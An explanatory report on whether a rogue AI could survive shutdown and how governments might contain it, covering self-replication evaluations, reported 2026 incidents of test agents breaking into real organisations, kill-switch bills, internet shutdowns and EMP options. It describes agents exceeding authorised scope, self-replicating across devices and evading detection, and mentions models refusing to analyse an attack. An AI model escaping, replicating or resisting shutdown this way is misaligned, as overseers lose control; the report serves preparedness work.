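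DiXi Group's forecast for Ukraine's power supply in the winter of 2026–27 depends heavily on whether Russia intensifies its attacks. Without major new losses, the greatest shortfall would be 2.57 GW, and supply would fall short of demand in 8 per cent of hours. If attacks intensified, the figures would be 5.67 GW and 68 per cent, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*. The milder forecast leaves out damage to the grid, so it is probably too optimistic.

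Most of these figures come from Ukrainian officials and companies, who are asking for aid and also have reasons to keep Russia from learning about damage. Even so, Ukraine has clearly kept essential services going for years without restoring its pre-war capacity, using electricity, equipment and money from countries whose own power systems still work.

### A model of repair under attack

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why that outside help matters so much. It does not describe Ukraine or forecast anything about AI.

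Let F be the share of a society's normal function that is working. Each month, repair restores a share r of what is missing, and attacks destroy a share d of what is working. The monthly change in F is r(1 − F) − dF. F stops changing when repairs equal losses, at F = r/(r + d). If r is 0.20 and d is 0.05, F settles at 80 per cent.

In this version, repair crews work equally well however bad things get, as they might if all their supplies came from abroad. But crews usually need fuel, telephones and electricity from the system they are repairing. If the repair rate is instead r times the current level of function, the monthly change becomes rF(1 − F) − dF, and function settles at 1 − d/r, which is 75 per cent with the same numbers.

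The difference looks small until attacks become heavier:

| Share destroyed each month (d) | Level if repair has outside support | Level if repair depends on working systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 57% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 0% |

The last row is a threshold. When almost everything is broken, each unit of working function restores about r units a month and survives for 1/d months on average, so it restores about r/d units before an attack destroys it. At r = 0.20 and d = 0.05, that is four units, so function grows. Once d reaches 0.20, each unit restores at most one replacement, and fewer as function recovers because there is less left to repair, so the system can't sustain itself. An infection dies out for the same reason if each case causes fewer than one new case.

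Recovery is also much faster in the version with outside support. Starting from 5 per cent of normal function, with d at 0.05, a society passes 50 per cent in four months with that support, but takes about 23 months if repair depends on working systems. Fuel stores, radios, paper plans and other means of repair that don't rely on the damaged networks could therefore be worth far more than their normal usefulness suggests.

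In both versions the final level depends only on the ratio of d to r, so halving the losses has the same effect on it as doubling the speed of repair. The better choice depends on cost. Sobolev's remark suggests that in Ukraine protection would have been cheaper.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats function as one quantity, but Ukraine's generators can be working while the substations are not. It also assumes that attacks are steady, but real ones come in waves. Finally, it holds the repair rate r constant, although r falls when spare parts run out. If r dropped from 0.20 to 0.05, losses of 0.05 a month would be enough to cause complete collapse.

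Complete collapse may also be less likely than the table implies. Some outside help or manual repair usually remains, and even a little keeps function above zero. A rogue AI would also need electricity and networks, so its attacks might weaken as these failed. If the share destroyed each month were 0.20 times the current level of function, function would settle at 50 per cent instead of zero. That would still be a bad outcome, because every improvement would bring heavier attacks.

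The most serious problem is that nobody could safely estimate d from a quiet period, because a contained AI might be hiding. Gruetzemacher suggests that containment might hold if power came back while networks and consumer devices stayed disconnected. In the model, the safest first repairs are those that help people repair other things without giving the AI new ways to attack.

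## Could a rogue AI survive attempts to shut it off?

An AI can keep attacking repairs only if it survives its developer's attempt to switch it off. In tests, AI agents have carried out most of the steps needed to survive, sometimes in one unbroken sequence. But there seems to be no public case of an agent outlasting a determined effort to stop it. The most capable models also need hardware that is expensive and hard to hide.

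### What survival requires

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described a threat model called "rogue replication", in which AI agents copy themselves and operate beyond human control. The research group Palisade notes in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic also treat self-replication as a key capability in loss-of-control scenarios. Until recently, leading models could not complete every step of self-replication.

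*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides an AI's ability to replicate itself into four parts: obtaining resources, getting its weights out of the developer's systems, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. An AI would need much the same abilities to survive a shutdown.

To survive attempts to shut it off, a rogue AI would first need a copy of its model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so an agent running one of those models would have to steal them. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes this as quite difficult for current leading models. But other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. An agent running on one of these open-weight models wouldn't need to steal the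 weights, and the developer couldn't take back the copies people had already downloaded.

The essay also describes how an AI agent could spread without copying any model weights. Some agents, such as those built with the OpenClaw software, consist of a few text files and a free program that sends requests to a model running elsewhere. Copying the text files is enough to copy the agent. Each copy depends on an outside model, whose operator can refuse its requests. According to the essay, such agents are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but could be as hard to get rid of as computer viruses.

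A rogue AI would also need computing power. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, suggests in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that an AI could rent hardware from a cloud company and run on it. The AI's developer would then be unable to switch off that hardware. The cloud company could, but it might not notice anything unusual about a customer who pays on time.

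Renting hardware takes money, and the alternative is to use other people's without permission. There is already a small example of an agent raising money. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Identity checks are a useful barrier, since models in the *RepliBench* tests had trouble passing the "know your customer" checks companies use to establish who is opening an account.

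Finally, the AI has to escape notice. Running copies leave traces, so each one can continue only while the owner of its hardware fails to notice it or is willing to host it for payment. This is the hardest requirement to test, because a laboratory has no suspicious customers, unexpected electricity bills or police. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that researchers have found some models will act to avoid shutdown in artificial settings, but those findings don't show how long the models could avoid a real search.

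### From separate skills to a full sequence

*RepliBench* contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. One group tests whether an agent can create a copy of itself on another machine in a network, and whether that copy can then do the same. In 2025, models could start up machines at cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and extract model weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The paper concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving fast.

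The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a rise in AI models' success rate on self-replication tests from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. But the institute has seen these gains "only in controlled, simplified environments".

Scores on separate tasks can also overstate an agent's ability to replicate from start to finish. UK AI Security Institute researchers say that passing every task would not guarantee that an agent could complete the whole process. Suppose replication takes five steps and an agent succeeds at each one 60 per cent of the time. If it gets one attempt at each step and the steps are independent, it will complete all five about 8 per cent of the time. A real agent could often try again, which would considerably improve its chances, but a failed attempt might also alert somebody.

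In May 2026 Palisade tested whether three open-weight Qwen models could carry out the whole process: break into a vulnerable server, install a complete working copy of themselves there, and have the copy do the same to another server. All three succeeded. In one demonstration, the chain continued through three successive moves between machines. Earlier experiments had shown AI systems copying themselves, but only to machines they already had access to.

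The rate of improvement may matter more than the demonstration. Casanova-Mazet, one of the experts in the Live Science article, points out that success on Palisade's full sequence rose within 12 months from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's leading models, and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's. These figures are more worrying than AISI's because they cover a whole sequence. But the targets had a weakness for the agent to find, so the experiment didn't measure how often an agent would succeed against a company that keeps its software up to date.

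Also, no one was trying to remove Palisade's copies as they spread. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) introduced a test that comes a little closer to the situation after a disaster. An automated process regularly shuts down some of the services an agent has deployed to reclaim computing power, and the evaluators check whether the agent replicates in response. This process is still a much simpler opponent than a team of engineers who know they are dealing with a rogue AI and can change their methods.

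Two years ago, the case for worrying about AI replication rested mainly on what future systems might do. Models that anyone can download can now carry out the basic steps of replication in the laboratory. No one has yet shown that the copies can persist when people are actively looking for them.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious incident so far happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in an environment meant to be offline. Agents running the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

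METR's investigation, also from August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored, whereas early accounts said they were looking for the answers. Either way, they were pursuing a task that people had given them, using methods that nobody had authorised.

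Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before the developer did. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026) reports that Hugging Face asked leading American AI models to analyse the attack, but their safety restrictions made them refuse, so it turned to a Chinese model. This kind of delay could do more harm in a faster or more damaging attack.

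Nothing in the known course of events suggests that the agents kept going after OpenAI tried to stop them. OpenAI moved to contain them once it had identified them, and by the end of July it said it had contained the problem. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew there was anything to stop, so the incident is strong evidence that detection can be slow, but only weak evidence on whether a rogue AI could survive attempts to shut it off. A more capable group of agents might have used those nine days to set up copies elsewhere.

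Anthropic's incidents also took time to come to light. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some of them as early as April. Harmful code that one of the models published ran on 15 systems outside the test, where Anthropic could not simply switch it off.

Smaller violations are more common. METR had recorded 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions by late July, according to the Los Angeles Times. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI reviewed 122 test runs across seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The tests were deliberately permissive, with the usual misuse filters switched off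 and internet access allowed, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

Some experts think people have misread the incidents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the security around them was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face attack negligence. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counts three major escapes from test environments but objects to the word "rogue" because it suggests the software has a personality.

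Misra and Guerrero-Saade are probably right that better security would have prevented the attack. That is more encouraging for prevention than for recovery, which is needed only after security has failed somewhere. Loss of control can also be accidental. If several hundred agents were attacking a hospital's suppliers, the hospital would have much the same problem whether or not the agents were hostile.

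### Amodei's botnet warning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a similar group of agents could do far more damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of machines controlled through malicious software, usually without their owners' knowledge. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow further if AI becomes more powerful without safeguards.

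Amodei published the essay in September 2026, so he means the period from about March to September 2027. He worries that agents could be capable of this by then, but he doesn't predict that they will do it. He is warning about agents that are more capable than those in the Hugging Face incident but about as misaligned. He also uses the warning to argue for slowing down the whole industry. He heads a leading AI company, so he is well informed but not neutral.

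The word "persistent" matters most for recovery, and it could describe either the infected devices or the AI itself. Criminals have built large botnets for years with ordinary malicious software, which is small and needs little computing power. An AI could run on a few powerful servers and direct millions of infected devices in the same way. If people found the servers and shut them down, the AI would be gone, but the infected devices might remain for someone else to use. A botnet in which the AI itself ran on the infected devices would be much harder to shut down, but also much harder to build.

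### How much hardware would it need?

Anthropic published experiments on the second kind of botnet on 12 October 2026. Its researchers bought fifteen unbranded Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split one model across them, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The model had 26 billion parameters, and the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). At that speed, a 300-word email would take about 17 minutes and a 100,000-token job would take three days.

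The researchers then tested whether a model could spread across eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device instead of copying itself, because it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. The researchers had also left the devices open to anyone who connected, and they describe the result as an upper limit on what would happen in the real world.

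The models that can manage the whole sequence are therefore too large for cheap devices, and smaller models cannot yet do it reliably. This is the best argument against the idea that a rogue AI could survive everywhere at once. The boxes had between 1 and 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026), so holding a one-terabyte model would take at least 250 of them.

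Spreading a model so thinly would also make it fragile, because it stops working if any part is missing. Suppose each box is switched on and connected 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All fifteen boxes in Anthropic's experiment would then be available together 86 per cent of the time, but 250 boxes would be available together only 8 per cent of the time. An AI could reduce the problem by keeping spare copies of each part, but it would then need even more boxes and have to keep track of them all.

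Even a very large botnet would have little computing power. Anthropic based an estimate on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, most of them Android TV boxes. According to Centrum.cz, a botnet of similar size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, but its total computing power would equal that of at most about 40 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Leading AI companies use tens of thousands of such chips or more.

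To run a highly capable model at a useful speed, a rogue AI would need equipment closer to what AI companies use. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model would fill at least 13 of them, and 13 H100s at full load draw about nine kilowatts, as much as several homes. Compressed versions of a model need less memory and power. These machines are expensive, and people normally pay for them, cool them and replace failed parts. An AI without robots or human helpers could do none of the physical work. Defenders could close its cloud accounts, block its payments and stop deliveries of new chips, and governments might also cut off networks or power.

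Slow copying would also help defenders. In Anthropic's experiments, the smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a new device, and the larger one took 71 to 150 hours. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when internet providers quarantined customers whose home devices were infected with Mirai, a botnet from 2016, 92 per cent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent when customers received no notice.

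A rough estimate from these figures, assuming infections disappear at a steady rate, is that the average infection lasts about five and a half days with quarantine and a little over ten without it. With quarantine, a copy that needs 150 hours (just over six days) to set up a replacement would usually be gone before it finished, so the number of copies would shrink. Without quarantine, the same copies would slightly more than replace themselves if every attempt worked. Copies that needed only 28 hours would multiply in both cases.

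A fairly modest increase in copying speed could therefore change the outcome from decline to growth, as could inaction by internet providers in some countries. Early detection would matter just as much. At the smaller model's speeds, the nine days between the start of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's discovery would have been enough for four to seven rounds of copying.

A rogue AI could also be harder to remove than Mirai, because it could change its behaviour when people began removing it. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports Anthropic's view that a replicating model, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself. Centrum.cz describes an academic project from June 2026 in which a self-spreading program adapted its attack to each environment it met, though only inside an isolated network. In Anthropic's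 experiments, a small model successfully set itself up 45 per cent of the time at first. This rose to between 61 and 84 per cent when each generation passed notes on to the next.

Small models may also soon be able to replicate on their own. Anthropic estimates that they will reach this point by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. It recommends making devices harder to infect and preparing for a world in which such replicators are permanent. Extrapolations like this one are uncertain, and the first models able to replicate would presumably be slow and limited, but they could still be a lasting nuisance, as ordinary botnets are.

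These hardware limits don't apply to dormant copies, because a terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary hard drive. If the rogue AI were based on an open-weight model, many people would already have the weights for legitimate reasons, and deleting every copy would be unrealistic. Defenders would instead have to prevent the model from running on enough hardware to do serious harm, and remove the instructions, passwords and stolen access that turned an ordinary model into a dangerous agent.

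A rogue AI would probably have to choose between being highly capable and staying hidden. Small copies on neglected household devices might last for years without achieving much. A highly capable AI would need a data centre or something like it, which people could find by its electricity use and purchases. Its best chance of survival would be to run where the owner would not turn it off, or in a country whose government refused to force the owner to.

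## What could governments do to stop an AI that has spread?

A developer can quickly stop an AI that runs only on the developer's own servers. Staff end the running processes, refuse new requests and cancel the keys that customers' programs use to reach the model. This also stops agents that keep their files on other people's computers but depend on a model hosted by a company, such as the OpenClaw agents described earlier. These agents can resume if someone, or their own software, connects them to a different model, so stopping them reliably might take several companies acting within hours of each other.

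The developer's kill switch has no effect on a copy that runs on someone else's hardware with its own weights, because that copy needs nothing from the developer. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

Governments can do more than developers, because they can give orders to cloud companies, internet providers and electricity firms. But the more they order shut down, the more people lose services they need.

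### Kill switches and the law

After the incidents of summer 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC says organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connections to the network and the model. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, passwords and keys that soon expire. Short-lived keys would help even after an escape, because a key that lasts an hour expires before most investigators have started work, whereas a permanent key might still give the agent access years later.

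This advice isn't binding, and many organisations probably couldn't follow it yet. ITPro reports that 79 per cent of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 per cent.

In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents and to support the people affected, according to Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment*. Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents* reports that the government accepts a serious incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies its existing arrangements are designed for.

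Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down their own models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would cover a system if the computing power to develop it would cost more than $100 million and the company that runs it earns at least $500 million a year from it.

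Officials could issue an emergency order if an AI sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitoring or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. They could also issue one if unintended behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell the company to disable one capability or reduce the model's computing power. The company would carry out the order itself, because the bill gives the government no direct access to the company's servers.

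The trigger about weights is probably the most useful of these for preventing a long disaster, since an order at that point might come before a copy had left the company. Once a copy has left, the company could obey every order without affecting it. The revenue threshold excludes developers that give their models away and earn little from them, though such models are the easiest for a rogue AI to run elsewhere. The bill would also require the company to preserve the model's weights. Investigators would need them, but someone would then have to guard a working copy of the AI that caused the emergency.

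Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models and leave the companies in charge of using it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance the bill, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House eight days later.

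The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act is more modest, but it comes closest to addressing copies of an AI that have spread elsewhere. It would have the standards institute NIST work out how organisations can discover, identify and control the AI agents on their networks.

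By early October, Congress had passed none of these bills. The House was on a break until after the November elections. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again.

### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher sorts possible measures into three classes by how much infrastructure officials have to restrict, with a kill switch at the mild end. He gives separate measures for an adversary and for an accident.

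| Class | What officials restrict | Measures against an adversary | Measures for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, points at which a person must approve an action |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, networks, robots | Splitting up or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
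| 2 | Critical infrastructure generally, including power and production | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic harm | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

If the hypothetical company that maintains software for banks and electricity firms shut off its own servers, that would be a Class 0 measure. The next step would be much larger. Gruetzemacher thinks officials would probably never need to close just two or three data centres, because an AI that survives the closure of one has probably spread to many.

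Class 1 works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can find and control. A capable adversary might have moved to home devices or other equipment that nobody considers critical. Closing data centres would still deprive such an AI of the hardware on which the most capable models run, so Class 1 could make it much weaker even if some copies kept running.

The right class of measures also depends on timing. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes, when it has no backup locations and still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. Measures that would work then might fail a week later. His opposite extreme is a highly capable AI that is deeply embedded in infrastructure and has prepared for attempts to contain it. He also describes a swarm of less capable agents that are hard to remove because there are many of them in many places.

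He sorts adversarial cases by the AI's capability and by its entrenchment in critical infrastructure. The swarm doesn't fit this scheme well, because an AI can be on a million television boxes without anyone depending on it. Officials could disconnect those boxes with little disruption if they could find them. An AI that ran a single national power grid would be easy to find but very hard to switch off. A plan therefore needs to assess separately how widely an AI has spread and how much people rely on it.

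Class 2 would probably harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases in which people are about to lose control of their future, with approval at the highest political level based on very strong evidence. He concedes that such evidence may not be available quickly, which might make Class 2 a last resort.

Automatic triggers would be faster, but he thinks they generally don't suit Class 2, because a false alarm would be catastrophic. If a trigger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of shutting down the power by mistake on any given day, the chance that it will do so at least once in ten years is 31 per cent.

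Gruetzemacher suggests that the people who control infrastructure may need to shut it down by default, without waiting for orders, when nobody can reach them. He also wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems if someone tampers with the breakers. Both ideas make it harder for an AI to prevent a shutdown but easier for it to cause one. An AI could cause a blackout just by cutting these people's phone lines or damaging a breaker. That might be acceptable for one data centre, where a needless shutdown would do little harm, but it seems too dangerous for a national power grid.

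### Shutting down the internet

The most extreme measures have had little serious study. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the US research organisation RAND, examines what a government could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer looked for measures that one government could in principle carry out quickly and alone. He considered a global internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse and specialised AI systems, and found none of them dependable.

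A global shutdown is difficult because the internet consists of tens of thousands of independently run networks and has no central switch. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and routers use those announcements to direct traffic. If a network withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet can no longer reach it.

A government can shut down the internet within its own borders if a few companies carry most of the traffic. Egypt's government took nearly all of the country's networks offline for about five days in 2011. Doing the same worldwide would require either almost every government to cooperate or some way to sabotage networks in countries that refused. Disabling the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, would be less effective. Most people would not be able to find anything online,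 but an AI that had stored the addresses could still connect to other computers.

Gruetzemacher cites Vermeer on the difficulty of a complete shutdown, but says that a partial one would still disrupt the AI. He accepts that the AI would probably continue to spread elsewhere. A partial shutdown helps only if the AI needs to communicate over long distances to do harm. Agents attacking banks in another country need to do this, as does a model split across hundreds of home devices. A copy inside a single data centre has less need to, because the machines are connected by their own cables and could keep working without an outside link.

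Responders need communications as well. In October 2021, Facebook accidentally stopped announcing its network to the rest of the internet and went offline for about six hours. Its engineers could not use their normal tools to fix the fault, because those tools relied on the same network. In a national shutdown, the people searching for the AI would have a similar problem unless they had radios or separate lines ready. They would also need a way to tell everyone when to reconnect.

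### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the atmosphere can damage electronics over a large area without destroying buildings. Its gamma rays knock electrons loose from the air, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces an intense pulse of radio energy. Wires on the ground act as antennas and carry the surge into attached equipment. A slower part of the pulse drives currents through long power lines and can damage the large transformers that connect them.

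The United States saw the effect of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse in 1962, when it set off a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific and streetlights failed in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. An explosion at that height has a direct line to the ground up to about 2,200 kilometres away in every direction, so one weapon might seem enough to cover most of a continent.

But the pulse is much weaker over most of that area than at its strongest. According to Vermeer, covering the contiguous United States at high field strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. The contiguous states have an area of about 8.1 million square kilometres, so each weapon would cover roughly 80,000 to 160,000 square kilometres. The smaller figure is about the size of Austria.

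If an AI had spread worldwide, covering all the world's land except Antarctica at the same density would take between 800 and 1,700 detonations. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, so this is physically possible. But other nuclear powers would see hundreds of missiles heading towards them and could hardly be sure that the AI was the target.

The plan assumes that the pulse would disable the AI's hardware. Modern chips run on low voltages and may be more fragile than the equipment of 1962, but how they would respond across a whole country is uncertain. Metal enclosures and surge protection reduce the damage, so a well-protected data centre might survive a pulse that ruined a nearby hospital. The plan also assumes that the AI could not recover faster than the people around it. That is plausible if the AI has no robots or human helpers, but it is a weak basis for destroying a continent's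 power supply.

Governments would have the most reason to use an electromagnetic pulse if nobody knew where the AI's copies were, because otherwise officials could disconnect or destroy the right buildings one by one. But they would then have to cover the largest area and do the most harm. For recovery, the strongest argument against a pulse is probably that it is much harder to reverse than an internet shutdown. Internet providers can restore their connections once they agree to, while a burnt-out transformer can take more than a year to replace.

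Gruetzemacher does not rule out a pulse, which he writes could create Class 2 conditions. He mentions it when discussing what to do if nobody can coordinate with the people who control the infrastructure. If people could still switch off the power by hand, even at thousands of sites, that would have the same effect with far less permanent damage.

### Why a shutdown would leave copies behind

If governments cut the internet or the power, the AI's weights would stay on disk, along with any program that starts the model when the machine comes back on. An electromagnetic pulse would destroy some of the disks, but an unplugged drive in a metal case would have a good chance of surviving. If 10,000 drives held the weights and the pulse ruined 99.9 per cent of them, ten copies would remain.

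The copies that survive a shutdown might not need long to restore the AI's numbers. Suppose a shutdown permanently removes 90 per cent of the running copies, and each remaining copy sets up one more every two days once the networks return, which is close to the speed of the smaller model in Anthropic's experiments with television boxes. The number of copies would return to its old level in about a week, or about two weeks if the shutdown removed 99 per cent. A tenfold cut in surviving copies would therefore gain only about one extra week, whereas closing the security flaws that let the AI spread could keep the number from growing at all.

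Fixing those software flaws is harder during an internet shutdown, because companies normally send out repairs online. Before a shutdown, governments would need to arrange another way to deliver them, perhaps on physical disks that technicians could check, or over a small network kept open only for this, although the AI might use that network too.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

Even if these measures would work, officials might not choose well among them. RAND tested officials' likely choices in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of four runs of the exercise, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. They had to work out what the attack meant for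 national security, discuss possible responses and recommend one.

The participants' first difficulty was working out who was behind the attack. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A government might threaten retaliation if it thought China had ordered the attack, but if it blamed a rogue AI, it would need China's help to shut down copies on Chinese servers. Threats made in the first days could make that help much harder to get.

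After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents were probably responsible, even though it still had records of what they had done. If someone had stolen the model's weights or downloaded them legally, there might have been no such records.

Many participants thought that the United States lacked the means to respond to an attack like the one in the scenario. They said that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. Smith and colleagues report three priorities: the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Backup systems are the most practical form of resilience, provided they don't share networks and software with the systems they replace.

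This was a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined event rather than operate real equipment. Such exercises are good at finding gaps in a plan, because participants soon notice if nobody knows who can order a shutdown, or if two departments each expect the other to do it. Even a few runs can expose a common problem. If a problem would affect half of all groups, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of four independent groups would run into it. The chance is only 34 per cent for a problem that would affect one group in ten.

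A tabletop exercise can't show that a shutdown would stop a rogue AI, because no AI is resisting it. RAND's designers decided in advance how far the agents had spread, so the participants' pessimism is partly a reaction to that choice, and "nearly impossible" shouldn't be read as an estimate of what would happen in a real attack. The participants also faced none of the tiredness or public anger of a long crisis, which could greatly affect how long officials keep the power off. The finding about attribution is more dependable, because it concerns how people choose between responses, which the exercise did test.

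Governments would need technical trials to learn whether the measures work. They could disconnect part of a real network for an hour, or test whether hospital staff can run a ward without online systems. In an isolated network, one team could try to keep a program running while another tries to remove it.

### Plans for what follows containment

Participants in RAND's exercises asked for a response plan, and researchers have begun to write some. Gruetzemacher reviews several from 2025. He says RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, is a framework that emphasises organisational readiness and coordination among the many parties involved. Boudreaux, who worked on the exercises, and his RAND colleagues argue that planning is urgent and outline the institutions and governance it would need. Stix and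 colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, wrote a playbook that Gruetzemacher considers thorough and more specific. It includes a taxonomy of loss-of-control incidents, an idea he builds on in his own classes.

Readiness and coordination would help most in the first days, when officials need to know whom to call and who has the authority to act. Someone would later need the authority to end containment. A security agency will want to wait until it is certain that the AI is gone, while a health ministry will see patients dying because of the delay. Unless governments settle beforehand who decides and what evidence is enough, the decision may go to whichever department has more influence.

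Gruetzemacher recommends bringing computers back in a restricted "safe mode", in which they can run tests but not resume normal work until people have verified that the threat is gone. Data centres might need a version of this mode built for loss of control. He also suggests automating the checks where possible. Automation seems sensible after an accident, but an adversary could learn what the checks look for and evade them.

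He thinks replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts anyone would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence.

Reconnecting in stages would be much less disruptive. Suppose a country has twenty regions and waits two weeks after each step to see whether the attacks resume. If it reconnects one region at a time, the last will come back after 38 weeks. If it reconnects one region first, then two, four, eight and the last five, everyone will be connected after eight weeks. If the attacks resumed early on, they would affect only a few regions. But an AI could stay dormant until most of the country was back, so a quiet first month would be much weaker evidence that the danger had passed than it would be after an accident.

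Gruetzemacher thinks governments should judge recovery by its speed, by whether people still have a real choice about their future, and by whether legitimate government has continued throughout. A country would do badly by this standard if it restored electricity in a month by handing control of the grid to another AI that nobody could switch off.

Gruetzemacher argues that preparation makes containment more likely, because officials who know that the country has food stocks, medicines and spare sources of power will be more willing to order a shutdown in time. He also expects these preparations to deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because it would be less sure of succeeding. The effect on officials seems more dependable than the effect on the AI. As Gruetzemacher points out, an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may have little to lose by trying. Deterrence also can't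 prevent an accidental loss of control, because nobody decides to cause one.

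## What if society depends too much on the AI to switch it off?

A working kill switch is of little use if people depend on the AI too much to press it. The electricity firm in the hypothetical case would be in this position, since it has relied on its agents for years.

### How an AI becomes entrenched

Entrenchment usually builds up through decisions that each make sense at the time. A firm that hands a task to an AI will probably keep the old method as a backup at first. But the backup costs money and hardly anyone uses it, so eventually a manager sells the equipment or lets the software licence lapse. After that, the firm can't return to the old method in a day, even if everyone wants to.

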